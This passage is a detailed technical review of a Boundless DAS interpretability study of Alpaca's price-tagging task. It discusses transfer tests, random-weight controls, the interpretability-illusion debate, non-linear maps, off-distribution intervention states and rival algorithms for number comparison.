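None of these results rules out a subspace that stores both the price and the lower bound to be compared later, because such a subspace would work for any bracket.

The test also covers only one change of bracket. Both brackets are 3.00 dollars wide, and Alpaca does better on them than its average of 0.85. The highest score held steady, but the standard deviation of IIA across sites fell from 0.17 to 0.13 on the second bracket, so good and bad sites differed less. Some subspaces may have transferred less well than the best one, although a different balance of price regions in the test pairs could also have caused the drop.

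### Added text

Wu and colleagues next placed irrelevant sentences before the prompt and reused the two-bound subspaces from the main experiment. GPT-4 wrote twenty such sentences. Alpaca's task accuracy was 0.84, the highest IIA was 0.83, and the map of scores correlated at 0.99 with the original.

The first version of the paper tested only two additions, "Price Tagging game!", which is related to the task, and a *New York Times* headline about frogs and flowers. The highest IIA was 0.83 with the first and 0.85 with the headline. Twenty sentences are a better sample, but an average over them can hide an exception. If the swap scored 0.85 after nineteen of the sentences and only 0.50 after the other, the average would still be 0.83.

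Added text shifts every token that follows it. A 12-token sentence moves the line break after the price from position 75 to position 87, so the subspace learned at 75 has to work at 87. The result therefore rules out the possibility that the swap works only at a particular position number or after a particular opening.

The result's survival with a sentence added at the start is less surprising than it sounds, because LLaMA's attention depends on the distance between two tokens rather than on their position numbers. The added sentence leaves all the distances within the original prompt unchanged, including those between the price and the two bounds, and the same line breaks and field markers surround the price. Adding text between the bounds and the price would be a harder test because Alpaca would have to carry information about the bounds over a longer distance. It would be harder still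 if that text included an irrelevant amount of money, which Alpaca would have to distinguish from the bounds.

### True and False

The last of these tests replaces yes and no with "True" and "False" in the instruction but keeps the subspaces found with the yes-and-no prompts. It checks for the possibility that the search found a direction that directly raises the probability of "Yes", without any comparison.

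Suppose a base price is below its bracket and a swap makes the lower-bound variable true. With the new instruction, the candidate predicts "True". If the swapped direction only raises the probability of "Yes", the swap would fail, because "Yes" is no longer an allowed answer. The swap should still work if the direction encodes the result of the comparison, because Alpaca can turn that result into either word later.

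The highest IIA was 0.83, so at the best sites the subspaces didn't depend on the words "Yes" and "No". But the correlation with the original map was only 0.87. Wu and colleagues found that the scores had dropped near the end of the computation, at the last token in the top three layers searched. When they left out these three of the roughly 90 sites, the correlation rose to 0.92, and the share of variation in the new scores that the original map doesn't account for fell from about 24% to about 15%.

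The researchers inferred that, in most of the network, the subspaces hold information that can lead to either pair of answer words, and that this information becomes tied to a particular pair only near the output.

The inference is plausible, but the search could also have produced the pattern. Near the output, directions that raise the probability of "Yes" are easy to find, and training may select them even if other directions there still encode the comparison. Running the search there on a mixture of yes-and-no and True-and-False prompts could test this. If it found a subspace that worked for both, the comparison would still be present in a form that doesn't depend on the answer words.

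"Yes" and "True" are also close in meaning, so a subspace might hold a general tendency to answer affirmatively, which would transfer between these two pairs of words without any comparison. The score of 0.83 is well above the 0.65 expected if the subspace carried the source's final answer. But it is too close to 0.80 to rule out a subspace that makes Alpaca answer affirmatively whenever the source price is above its lower bound. Wu's tutorial does rule this out for lower-bound swaps, but only with "yes" and "no" as answers. Unrelated answer words, such as "red" and "blue", would make a clearer test.

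A drop of 0.03 is still small for subspaces this wide. The same changes removed the effect of subspaces that the search found in a network with random weights, so the tests can detect at least some kinds of overfitting.

### Changes that remain untested on Alpaca

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks all come from one family. None of their tests changes the core of the instruction, in which the price has to lie "between" two amounts, the lower amount comes first, and a positive answer means that the price is inside the range.

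| Change | Example | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the comparison | "more than 3.50 but less than 8.50 dollars" | Whether the subspaces depend on the word "between" |
| Order of the bounds | "below 8.50 and above 3.50 dollars" | Whether the variable follows the lower amount or the first amount |
| Negation | "say no only if it costs between 3.50 and 8.50 dollars, otherwise yes" | Whether the subspace holds the comparison or a leaning towards Yes |
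| Currency or unit | Euros or kilograms | Whether the variable is about prices or about numbers |
| Number range | Amounts above 9.99 | Whether the comparison works with numbers of different lengths |
| More than one condition | A price between two amounts and a weight below a limit | Whether Alpaca can keep several comparisons apart |
| New numbers for the upper bound | Training on one bracket and testing on another | Whether the upper-bound variable transfers as the lower-bound variable does |

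The order of the bounds affects what the variables should be called. In every prompt that Wu and colleagues used, the lower bound came first, so "the price is above the lower bound" and "the price is above the first amount" were equivalent. If the upper bound came first, the two descriptions would give different predictions. For example, with bounds given as 8.50 and 3.50, a price of 6.00 is above the lower bound but below the first amount.

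A negated instruction would distinguish the comparison from the answer more clearly than changing the answer words to True and False. Under the negated instruction in the table, the correct answer for a price inside the bracket is No. The lower-bound variable keeps its value, but its effect on the answer reverses. For example, suppose the base price is 1.50, the source price is 6.00, and both have the bracket 3.50 to 8.50. The answer for the base is Yes before the swap, and swapping in a true lower-bound variable should change it to No. A subspace that pushes the answer towards Yes would leave it at Yes.

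Every amount in the study has one digit before the decimal point and two after it, so comparing digits from left to right always gives the right order. LLaMA's tokenizer also splits numbers into single digits. The same method fails on 12.50 and 9.80, where the larger number starts with the smaller digit. A subspace that works for all amounts up to 9.99 may therefore hold the result of this digit comparison rather than a more general comparison of quantities.

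The missing upper-bound test would be the easiest to add, since it needs only the existing method and two fixed brackets. The two-bound candidate transferred to prompts with added text and to the answer words True and False, but those tests don't change the bounds as the new-bracket test does. The main experiment also drew new brackets for the upper-bound variable, so some transfer is likely.

### Later work on whether learned subspaces transfer

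In the closest follow-up, Huang and colleagues looked for both comparisons in a different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on their reworded price task with its wider range of amounts. They found the lower-bound comparison most useful for their purpose in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound comparison in layers 11 and 12, both at the token for the whole-number part of the price. This suggests that the same two variables are useful for describing another model. It doesn't show that Alpaca's subspaces would transfer to the new wording or range, because they ran a new search.

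They then changed the prompts and kept the subspaces fixed. They took a subspace's value from an altered prompt, put it into ordinary prompts that the model had answered correctly, and checked whether the results matched the algorithm's predictions. If so, they treated the model's answer to the altered prompt as likely to be correct. Wu and colleagues never swapped values between two prompt formats in this way.

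With another currency sign, the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. Prediction was measured by the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For the subspaces, this fell from 0.907 on ordinary prompts to 0.856 with the new sign. A probe on the prompt's last token did better on ordinary prompts, at 0.955, but fell to 0.627 with the new sign. The subspaces evidently kept much of their meaning under this change, which nobody has tried on Alpaca. These scores are not IIAs, so they don't show how often a swap would succeed.

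Huang and colleagues also noticed that the model may take a shortcut when the price is below the lower bound, answering No without checking the upper bound. That would fit the order of the layers. It would also mean that the upper-bound variable has a proper value on only some prompts, so a transfer test for it should include separate results for prices below the bracket.

Huang and colleagues also found that some subspaces in early layers had a high IIA but were poor at predicting which answers to altered prompts would be right. They suggest that the model computes these early values easily, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. A high IIA on the original prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that a subspace will be informative on other prompts.

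Work on grammar shows that transfer can be partial. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, studied sentences in which a phrase leaves a gap in its usual place, such as "I wonder what the lion ate" and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate", where the thing eaten comes before the verb instead of after it. They trained a single direction in Pythia language models on one or more kinds of sentence and applied it to others. The direction had a much larger effect on other sentences with a gap than on control sentences without one.

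Boguraev and colleagues cite the Alpaca study as evidence that learned subspaces "generalize strongly", but their own results suggest more caution. The effect they measured was weaker when the missing phrase changed from a person to a thing, even within the same kind of sentence, though linguists don't usually think this difference affects the structure. Transfer from sentences with one clause to sentences with two was also weak at several positions. Similarly, changing dollars to kilograms could weaken the effect of Alpaca's subspaces even though the comparison stays the same.

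In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found broader transfer on a task about conflicting descriptions. A prompt might give a cup one colour in reality and another in a painting, in someone's belief or in the past. They trained an eight-dimensional subspace to control which colour the model gave for one kind of context, then applied it unchanged to the other kinds. They rescaled the results so that 0 was the effect of a random subspace of the same size and 1 was the effect on the kind used in training. Transfer to the other kinds averaged 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B.

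In a second experiment in the same paper, which is more directly relevant to Alpaca, Steele and colleagues gave the model a rule that assigns blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, a subspace trained to change the reported colour did so every time but never changed which person the model chose. A subspace trained to change the chosen person did so every time, and changed the reported colour in only 32% of cases. The effects were less separate in Falcon3-3B, where the colour subspace also changed the chosen person in 49% of cases.

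A subspace that controls one use of a fact may not control another use of the same fact. Alpaca's subspaces worked for two pairs of answer words, but both times Alpaca used the comparison to say whether the price was in the bracket. The same subspace might have no effect if the instruction asked Alpaca to recommend a cheaper or a more expensive item depending on the lower-bound comparison.

A search can also produce a subspace that fails on new prompts of the same kind. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a Boundless DAS search for the carry in four-digit arithmetic, which used 1,024 training pairs and was run on two versions of a model. On 64 new pairs, swaps gave the predicted answer 1.6% of the time for one version and 12.5% for the other. Every pair required a changed digit, so a swap with no effect would score 0. The search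 used only a twentieth of the training data used for Alpaca, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the model represents the carry. It does show that a flexible search doesn't find a working subspace for every variable a researcher proposes.

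## Whether the search could have produced the result by itself

Each time Boundless DAS searches a site, it adjusts about 16.8 million numbers to make the predicted answer more likely. With that many numbers to adjust, it might connect the hidden state to the answer in a way that Alpaca never does on an ordinary prompt. IIA would then be high because of the search, and would be little evidence of how Alpaca works.

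Reviewers of the study asked whether IIA was well calibrated, and Wu and colleagues added two controls in response. One used a random rotation on Alpaca instead of the learned one, and the other ran the search on an untrained network.

### Random rotations

With a random rotation, the two-bound candidate's IIA at layer 10 and position 75 fell from 0.83 to 0.53. Scores at other positions also fell considerably. High scores therefore depend on which directions are swapped, and don't come from the test pairs or from swapping alone.

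This control is easy to pass. Suppose Alpaca stores the lower-bound variable along one direction. Swapping a random subspace that takes up 10% of the hidden state would, on average, move the value along that direction only a tenth of the way from the base's value to the source's, which is usually too little to change the answer. A random subspace would also miss an artificial route that the search had built. The control therefore shows that the learned directions are rare, but it doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

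The midpoint and bracket candidates are a better test of what the search can produce by itself. With the same search and the same number of parameters, they reached only 0.70 and 0.72. If the search could produce a match for any algorithm, it should have done better on these two. However, a single true/false value may be easier to fake than an amount of money or a pair of amounts.

A closer control would search for a true/false value that Alpaca has no reason to use, such as whether the last digit of the price is even. The search would try to make Alpaca answer Yes whenever the source price ends in an even digit and the base price is below its upper bound. If the search reached an IIA of 0.85, it could connect an irrelevant fact to the answer. Running three seeds at one site would take about four and a half hours on one processor. Wu and colleagues don't report such a test.

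### A network with random weights

For the other control, Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a LLaMA-7B with random weights, which has Alpaca's architecture but gets almost none of the price-tagging prompts right. They searched its first layer and found IIAs from 0% to 69%, depending on the token. A model that always gave the most common label would score 66%.

At the tokens with scores near 66%, the swap made "yes" or "no" the likely answer but didn't distinguish between them. The search could just as well steer the network to "dog" and "give". The 3 points above 66% mean little, because if each token had its own 1,000 test pairs, the highest of a dozen constant-answer scores would be between 68% and 69% by chance.

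The search made an untrained network produce chosen words that it would otherwise hardly ever produce, but it didn't make the network compare prices. An untrained network has no mechanism for answering yes or no, so the search had created the route to those words. Wu and colleagues concluded that the structure had arisen by chance, and that very large models may be more prone to such accidents.

The subspaces from the random network scored 0% on all the transfer tests, whereas Alpaca's highest score fell by at most 0.03. This is good evidence that Alpaca's subspaces are not the same kind of accident.

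The subspaces also scored 0% when Wu and colleagues tried them on a second random network. That result is less informative because a rotation picks out directions in one network's coordinates, which have no particular meaning in a separately initialised network. Alpaca's subspaces would probably also fail in a copy of LLaMA trained from a different starting point.

The random-weights control covers only the first layer, whereas Alpaca's best sites are in layer 10 and later. The effect of a swap in the first layer passes through 31 more layers of random weights before it reaches the answer. At the last token in layer 30, almost no computation remains after the swap, so the search might build an artificial route to the answer more easily there, and that route might transfer better. Searching the random network at layer 10 and position 75 would have been a closer comparison with the Alpaca result.

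An untrained network also lacks the learned directions that would give a search a more convincing way to produce the result artificially. Alpaca has learned many useful directions, perhaps including some that record comparisons of numbers and others that affect whether it answers Yes. A search could connect two such directions that are normally unrelated.

### Combining an ignored direction with a dormant one

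*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how such a connection can arise. Its example is the copying network that Laird also uses, whose hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$ and whose output is the third number plus twice the second. The table shows the result for a base of 1 and a source of 5.

| Direction swapped | Hidden state after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
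| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The first number varies but doesn't affect the output, and the second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. Swapping either one alone therefore leaves the output unchanged. Swapping along the direction between them uses the variation in the first number to change the second, which can change the output.

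This direction works for every pair of inputs, so testing it on new inputs would not expose it. Alpaca's transfer results are strong evidence against overfitting but weaker evidence against this problem, because a dormant direction may still be there when the brackets, the opening text or the answer words change.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small. In their test sentences, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives away a drink, and the text stops just before the recipient's name. The model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names, and measured how much a swap along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% would leave the two names equally likely.

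They searched inside one of the model's MLPs, the step in each layer that expands the hidden state into a longer vector, transforms each number, and compresses the result again. In GPT-2 Small the longer vector has 3,072 numbers and the compressed one has 768, so at least three quarters of the longer vector's independent directions have no effect on the compressed one.

| Swapped part | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
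|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that the compression ignores eliminated most of the direction's effect. Swapping the whole MLP vector didn't help either, which suggests that the MLP plays little part in the task. The effect also appeared with 100-dimensional subspaces, and a direction found after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers had an even stronger effect. Similar directions could make GPT2-XL, a larger model, give the wrong location for a landmark.

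The direction in the hidden state held up much better. Makelov and colleagues think such directions are less prone to the problem because everything the model has computed at a token must pass through that token's hidden state. They also found no direction in GPT-2 Small's hidden state that all the later components ignored. For the test in the table, they counted a direction as ignored if the three attention heads mainly responsible for copying the right name don't read it. An attention head is one of several units in a layer that bring in information from other tokens.

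The Alpaca study searched hidden states, where the risk is lower but still present. If only a few attention heads carry the comparison from position 75 to the end of the prompt, a direction that doesn't affect those heads is disconnected for this task, even if it affects other later components. The equivalent test on Alpaca would require identifying those heads, removing the part of the learned subspace that doesn't affect them, and repeating the swaps.

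### The dispute over "illusions"

Makelov and colleagues called these cases interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues rejected the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) and argued that a good method should be able to find such directions.

Their main technical argument is that the removal test also rejects the third number in the toy network, which both sides accept as a genuine route. The part of the third number's direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Swapping along this part with a base of 1 and a source of 5 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so most of the effect seems to come from the part that doesn't affect the output.

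This calculation leaves the part with a length of about 0.45, but the swap formula requires a direction of length 1. After rescaling to length 1, the hidden state becomes $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5, so the supposed loss disappears. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, which is incorrect for this example.

The correction doesn't settle the dispute, because the suspect direction also gives 5 when its remaining part has length 1, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the suspect direction takes the role of the genuine one if we describe the same hidden state in rotated coordinates. They argue that real models are different because attention heads and MLPs are meaningful units, and a rotation that mixed them would give a worse explanation.

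The reply is more convincing about the experiments. The MLP direction changed only about 4% of answers. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure and contrast it with IIAs of around 85% on Alpaca. They also point out that a large reduction in preference can be trivial. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference for it falls by about 50%, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to the same behavior, so one that consistently provides half of the effect matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

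In the GPT2-XL experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that this only trains the search to return the source's answer, and that the direction would probably fail on other facts. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where the test sentences used different names, objects, places and wording from the training sentences.

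Neither side ran new tests on Alpaca. Wu and colleagues' experiments were on GPT-2, where they could compare DAS with an earlier analysis of individual attention heads. Their search found the name order mainly in layer 8, where the two heads that mattered most were ones the earlier analysis had singled out. A similar independent check would be valuable for Alpaca, but nobody appears to have published an analysis of the heads it uses for price tagging.

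High IIA alone can't rule out a combination of ignored and dormant directions, since such a combination gets a perfect score in the toy network. But the details of the price-tagging task make a simple version unlikely. The ignored direction would have to distinguish prices above the lower bound from prices below it, so Alpaca would still have to supply that information. The dormant direction's effect would also have to depend on the base's upper bound, because a swap that merely pushed towards Yes would be unlikely to reach the 0.96 in Wu's tutorial. The search would have to connect the lower-bound information to the place where Alpaca combines the two comparisons. That would cast more doubt on where the lower-bound variable is than on whether it exists.

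### Why the map has to be simple

DAS uses a rotation to translate between the hidden state and the candidate's variables, but the theory allows any reversible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, the method can match any network with any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. These are that the network solves the task, that every input produces a different hidden state at each layer, and that each layer has, for every possible output, some hidden state that leads to it.

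Suppose every price-tagging prompt produces a distinct hidden state. An unrestricted map could identify the prompt from its hidden state, compute whether the price is above the lower bound, and write the result into one coordinate. After the swap, the reverse map could return any hidden state that makes the network give the predicted answer. Because the map would do all the reasoning, the midpoint and bracket candidates could also reach an IIA of 1, and we could no longer learn anything about Alpaca from the scores.

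Sutter and colleagues tested this using small reversible neural networks as flexible maps. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task with two names, and swapped part of the hidden state in a middle layer. The maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size. The maps also matched the algorithm to the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task.

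With rotations, by contrast, the largest model's IIA followed its progress on the task during training and came close to 100% only when training was complete. This result partly fills the gap left by the Alpaca study's random-weights control, because it covers a middle layer. But it doesn't replace a deeper search of the random LLaMA, because the model was much smaller than Alpaca and the task was different.

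A rotation can only form weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state. If Alpaca stored the price and the lower bound along two directions, a rotation could isolate their difference, $X - L$, but Alpaca's later layers would still have to turn that difference into true or false. A flexible map could do both. The rotation also limits what a swap can produce, because the new hidden state is always the base's hidden state plus part of the difference between the source's and the base's.

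These limits make the Alpaca result much more informative than the theorem might suggest. But a rotation can miss a variable that a network stores in a more complicated form, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. They also saw rotations occasionally score higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation may learn some of the task.

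The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and a search may not find one that works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested flexible maps on names absent from training, IIA was low. Transfer tests therefore help detect this kind of overfitting, though they can't reveal the dormant direction in the toy network.

### Hidden states that no prompt produces

A swap combines parts of two hidden states, and the result may be unlike any hidden state the network produces by itself. Suppose a network's normal states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The states $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*,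 proved that swapping coordinates will eventually produce states outside the normal range for almost any shape of that range.

In the price-tagging task, some swaps require a combination of values that no ordinary prompt can produce, even if the two-bound candidate is exactly right. If the base price is above its bracket and the source price is below its own, swapping the lower-bound variable makes both variables false, which would mean that a price is both below the lower bound and above the upper bound. These pairs make up 10% of the sample in the notebook on voting mechanisms.

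Grant and colleagues call such states harmless if the later computation responds to them as it would to normal ones, for instance because it uses only a number's sign. When both variables are false, the predicted answer is No, and a network that combines them with a logical AND would output No. The states are harmful when they activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs. Grant and colleagues also built an example in which such a swap gave the expected answer in one context and an unexpected one in another.

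One test of this effect used the Alpaca study's own setting, through a public notebook that reproduces the study's main result. The swapped hidden states were further from the normal ones than two samples of normal states are from each other. A term was then added to the training loss to pull each swapped state towards the average of normal states with the same variable values. With a small weight on this term, the swapped states moved closer to the normal range and IIA didn't fall.

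This is encouraging for the Alpaca result because it shows that high IIA doesn't require states as unusual as those the original search produces. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller distances make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out. The method also can't supply a target when both variables are false, because there are no normal states with those values to average.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that distance poorly predicts which swaps are harmful. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The planted units respond only when their input exceeds the highest level it reaches on any test prompt, so they never affect the model's ordinary answers to those prompts. Liu and Chen could tell whether a successful swap depended on the pathways by switching them off.

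One of their tasks was to continue a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When they ran DAS on models with planted pathways of the kinds that make individual neurons unusually active, those pathways supplied more than half of the shift towards the answer in 81 to 100% of successful swaps. Swaps that succeeded through a planted pathway also tended to be closer to the nearest normal state than other successful swaps, so a small distance did not rule out a planted pathway.

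A search will thus readily use a hidden pathway if a convenient one exists. Liu and Chen looked for such pathways in unmodified networks and found little sign of them in GPT-2 and Pythia, where at most 0.8% of successful swaps depended on neurons outside their usual range. One of the Pythia models has 6.9 billion parameters, about as many as Alpaca. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of the successful swaps on a grammar task depended on such neurons when the search ran at the final token and had to avoid the directions that normally carry the information. The search on Alpaca had no such restriction, but its subspaces were hundreds of dimensions wide, which gave it more room to find an unusual route than a search for a single direction has.

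Liu and Chen's test for these cases could be run on Alpaca without retraining. After a swap, the test holds each neuron in the later MLPs within the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the preference for that answer remains. The test is less reliable when each neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is abnormal. Still, if most lower-bound swaps gave the predicted answer under this restriction, it would be much harder to attribute Alpaca's high IIA to a route the search created.

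## What the case shows about reasoning in an instruction-tuned model

Wu and colleagues write that Alpaca does well at price tagging "because" it implements a simple algorithm with interpretable variables. This "because" combines three claims. The weakest is that Alpaca's hidden states contain the lower-bound and upper-bound variables and that both affect its answer. A stronger claim is that Alpaca joins the two with a logical AND, as in the two-bound candidate. The strongest is that Alpaca generally solves the task this way and would fail without the two variables.

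### How far the design supports each claim

The swaps are good evidence that Alpaca contains something that behaves like the lower-bound variable and affects the answer. The evidence for the upper-bound variable supports a similar conclusion, but it is weaker because that variable has no score of its own and no test on new brackets.

There is also some evidence that Alpaca combines the two variables with an AND. When the base price is above its bracket, swapping in a true lower-bound variable should leave the answer at No, and Wu's tutorial suggests that it usually does. But each swap in the study used a single source prompt, so the two values never came from different prompts. If the two-bound candidate is complete, the base's own price and bounds should not affect the answer once both values are swapped in. For example, one source could have a price of 7.50 and bounds of 2.00 and 6.00,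 which makes its lower-bound variable true. Another could have a price of 2.00 and bounds of 4.00 and 9.00, which makes its upper-bound variable true. Swapping in these two values should make Alpaca answer Yes for every base price, even though the correct answer to each source prompt is No. If some base prices still produced No, Alpaca would be using information beyond the two variables.

Even a perfect result on this test would show only that the two values combine as they would in an AND. A network can get the same effect by adding two numbers and applying a threshold to the sum.

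The claim about how Alpaca solves the task in general has the least support. A swap shows that changing a subspace can change the answer, but not that Alpaca needs that subspace. One way to test whether it does would be to replace the subspace with its average over many prompts, which removes its information about the current prompt, and measure how far accuracy falls below 85%. The test would have to cover position 75 and the end of the prompt together, because either site might make up for the loss of the other. Wu and colleagues also call Alpaca's performance "near-perfect", which is too strong for 85% accuracy. Their evidence is limited to prompts that ask about a price "between" two amounts.

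### Several algorithms can pass the same swaps

More than one algorithm may have an IIA of 1 on the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied how often this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of their networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. For two algorithms built from different logic gates, they tried assigning the variables to every possible group of neurons. They found 159 assignments with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm.

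The problem grew with network size. The median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 with two neurons per layer to 3,700 with five, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because this left less spare capacity.

These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may not have the same problem. They argue that anyone who expects it to disappear at larger scales should show why. They also point out that Wu and colleagues chose their few candidates by hand, and that nobody has a systematic way to choose them.

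Non-uniqueness is less of a problem among the four candidates for Alpaca than in the XOR network. The lower-bound, two-bound and bracket candidates could all be true at once, and the midpoint candidate scored well below the two-bound candidate at the sites searched. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm at two locations as two conflicting explanations, but in Alpaca the later location may just hold a copy of the variable from the earlier one.

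A more serious rival is an algorithm that Wu and colleagues didn't test. Suppose Alpaca stores two distances instead of two true/false values:

$$D_L = X - L, \qquad D_U = U - X, \qquad \text{Yes if } D_L > 0 \text{ and } D_U > 0$$

The source's $D_L$ is positive exactly when its lower-bound variable is true, so swapping either one gives the same predicted answer. The same holds for $D_U$ and the upper-bound variable. The distance algorithm would therefore get the same IIA as the two-bound candidate on any set of swaps, so neither more test pairs nor an IIA of 1 could distinguish them.

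Language models seem to represent such distances. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained linear probes on the hidden states of seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes could recover which of two numbers was larger and the ratio between them. This is only probing evidence, but it makes the distance algorithm a realistic possibility for Alpaca.

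The two algorithms predict the same answers from Alpaca after a swap, and Méloux and colleagues note that some researchers ask no more of an explanation than that. But the algorithms differ in how they would explain Alpaca's mistakes. If Alpaca stores the distance between the price and a bound, that distance is close to zero when the price is near the bound, so a little noise could change its sign. The boolean version gives no reason to expect more mistakes there. Checking whether the learned subspace encodes the size of the distance would help to decide between them.

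### How language models compare numbers

The study also doesn't explain how Alpaca turns the digits of two amounts into a true or false value. Wu and colleagues searched only hidden states, not the attention heads and MLPs that compute them. They say the same method could search individual heads.

Work on other models gives some idea of what they might have found. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced the parts of GPT-2 that decide whether one number is greater than another, but they couldn't show that the way GPT-2 represents numbers plays a causal role. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, went further with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of about Alpaca's size. They gave it prompts ending in "The maximum of 60 and 10 is", with various two-digit numbers, and traced the comparison through three layers:

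1. By layer 13, the hidden state at each number represents its size along a single direction.
2. In layer 14, one attention head copies the first number's size to the position of the second. The two sizes now lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so together they form a plane.
3. Neurons in layer 14's MLP make partial comparisons, each for a limited range of numbers.
4. Neurons in layer 15's MLP combine these into one comparison that works over the whole range, and write the result along a single direction as a two-valued flag.

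Hindupur and colleagues found 12 neurons in the two MLPs that contribute most of this effect. When they held those neurons at their old values, swapping the two sizes changed the answer much less often.

If Alpaca works similarly, one or more attention heads would bring the bounds to the price, and a few MLP neurons would turn the amounts into the two variables. This matters for deciding whether the subspaces hold amounts or results. In Qwen, the hidden state goes from holding two amounts to holding a finished comparison within two layers. Wu and colleagues searched every fifth layer, so the whole comparison could have happened between two of the layers they searched. Searching each layer from 5 to 10 at position 75 would be a better way to find the change.

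The experiments with three numbers are even closer to price tagging. At each number, Qwen sets a flag that records whether that number is the largest so far. In a price-tagging prompt, a flag like this at the price would be the opposite of the upper-bound variable, because the upper bound is always the larger bound. But finding a maximum doesn't require comparing the last number with the smallest, so Alpaca would need another comparison to check the price against the lower bound.

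Hindupur and colleagues say most of their evidence shows that these parts are sufficient to change the answer, not that Qwen needs them. They also used DAS to find some of the directions, so part of the analysis could have the same weaknesses as the Alpaca study. In one case, a direction trained to carry the second number's size at that number's position partly carried the result of the comparison instead. The neurons and the attention head are useful separate evidence because the rotation didn't create them.

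An approximate variable can also control a comparison. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The correct method is to convert both lengths to the same unit, but a model could also weigh two rough cues, the larger number in the first length and the larger unit in the second. The models made most of their mistakes when the two lengths were nearly equal, where these cues conflict.

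For Qwen3-4B-Base, the exact difference between two metric lengths explained 69% of the variation in how strongly the model preferred one answer, while the two rough cues explained 82%. When the lengths were nearly equal, the exact difference explained only 2% and the cues 76%. Sasaki and colleagues used DAS to take the number difference from one source and the unit difference from another. These swaps gave the predicted answer more often than swaps of the two converted lengths, but the researchers caution that their methods don't identify a unique mechanism.

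Prices in dollars and cents are easier to compare, and Yuchi and colleagues report that models made no mistakes when comparing numbers in the same notation. But Alpaca is an older model and did make mistakes. It could compute its lower-bound variable from rough cues such as the first digits, and the swaps would still score well because few randomly drawn prices are close enough to the bound for those cues to fail.

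Nobody has located where Alpaca combines the two comparisons with an AND either. The public rerun suggests that this happens after layer 15, which leaves about half the network to search. Searching for both variables and the finished answer at every later layer, over the last few tokens, would narrow the range.

### How the instruction could select the comparison

Alpaca also has to infer from the instruction that it should make these comparisons, since the same three amounts could appear in a request to add them up. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) studied this step in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, using pairs of tasks with the same input but different instructions, such as giving an animal's typical colour or saying whether it can fly.

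Bigoulaeva and colleagues first ran a model on the instruction and the input. Then they replaced the instruction with a filler token and copied in the hidden state from the instruction's last token, usually a full stop. This made the right answer more likely, so that hidden state must have carried information about the task. Copying two layers together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of copying each one separately. They conclude that the model forms a compact representation of the instruction before it reaches the input, and that this representation selects which later parts of the network process the input.

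One could compare Alpaca's answers under the price-tagging instruction with its answers under an instruction to answer Yes when the price is outside the same two bounds. If copying the hidden states at the full stop from one prompt to the other reversed the answers, those states would carry the choice of rule. The test should copy several layers at once, since copying one layer might have little effect.

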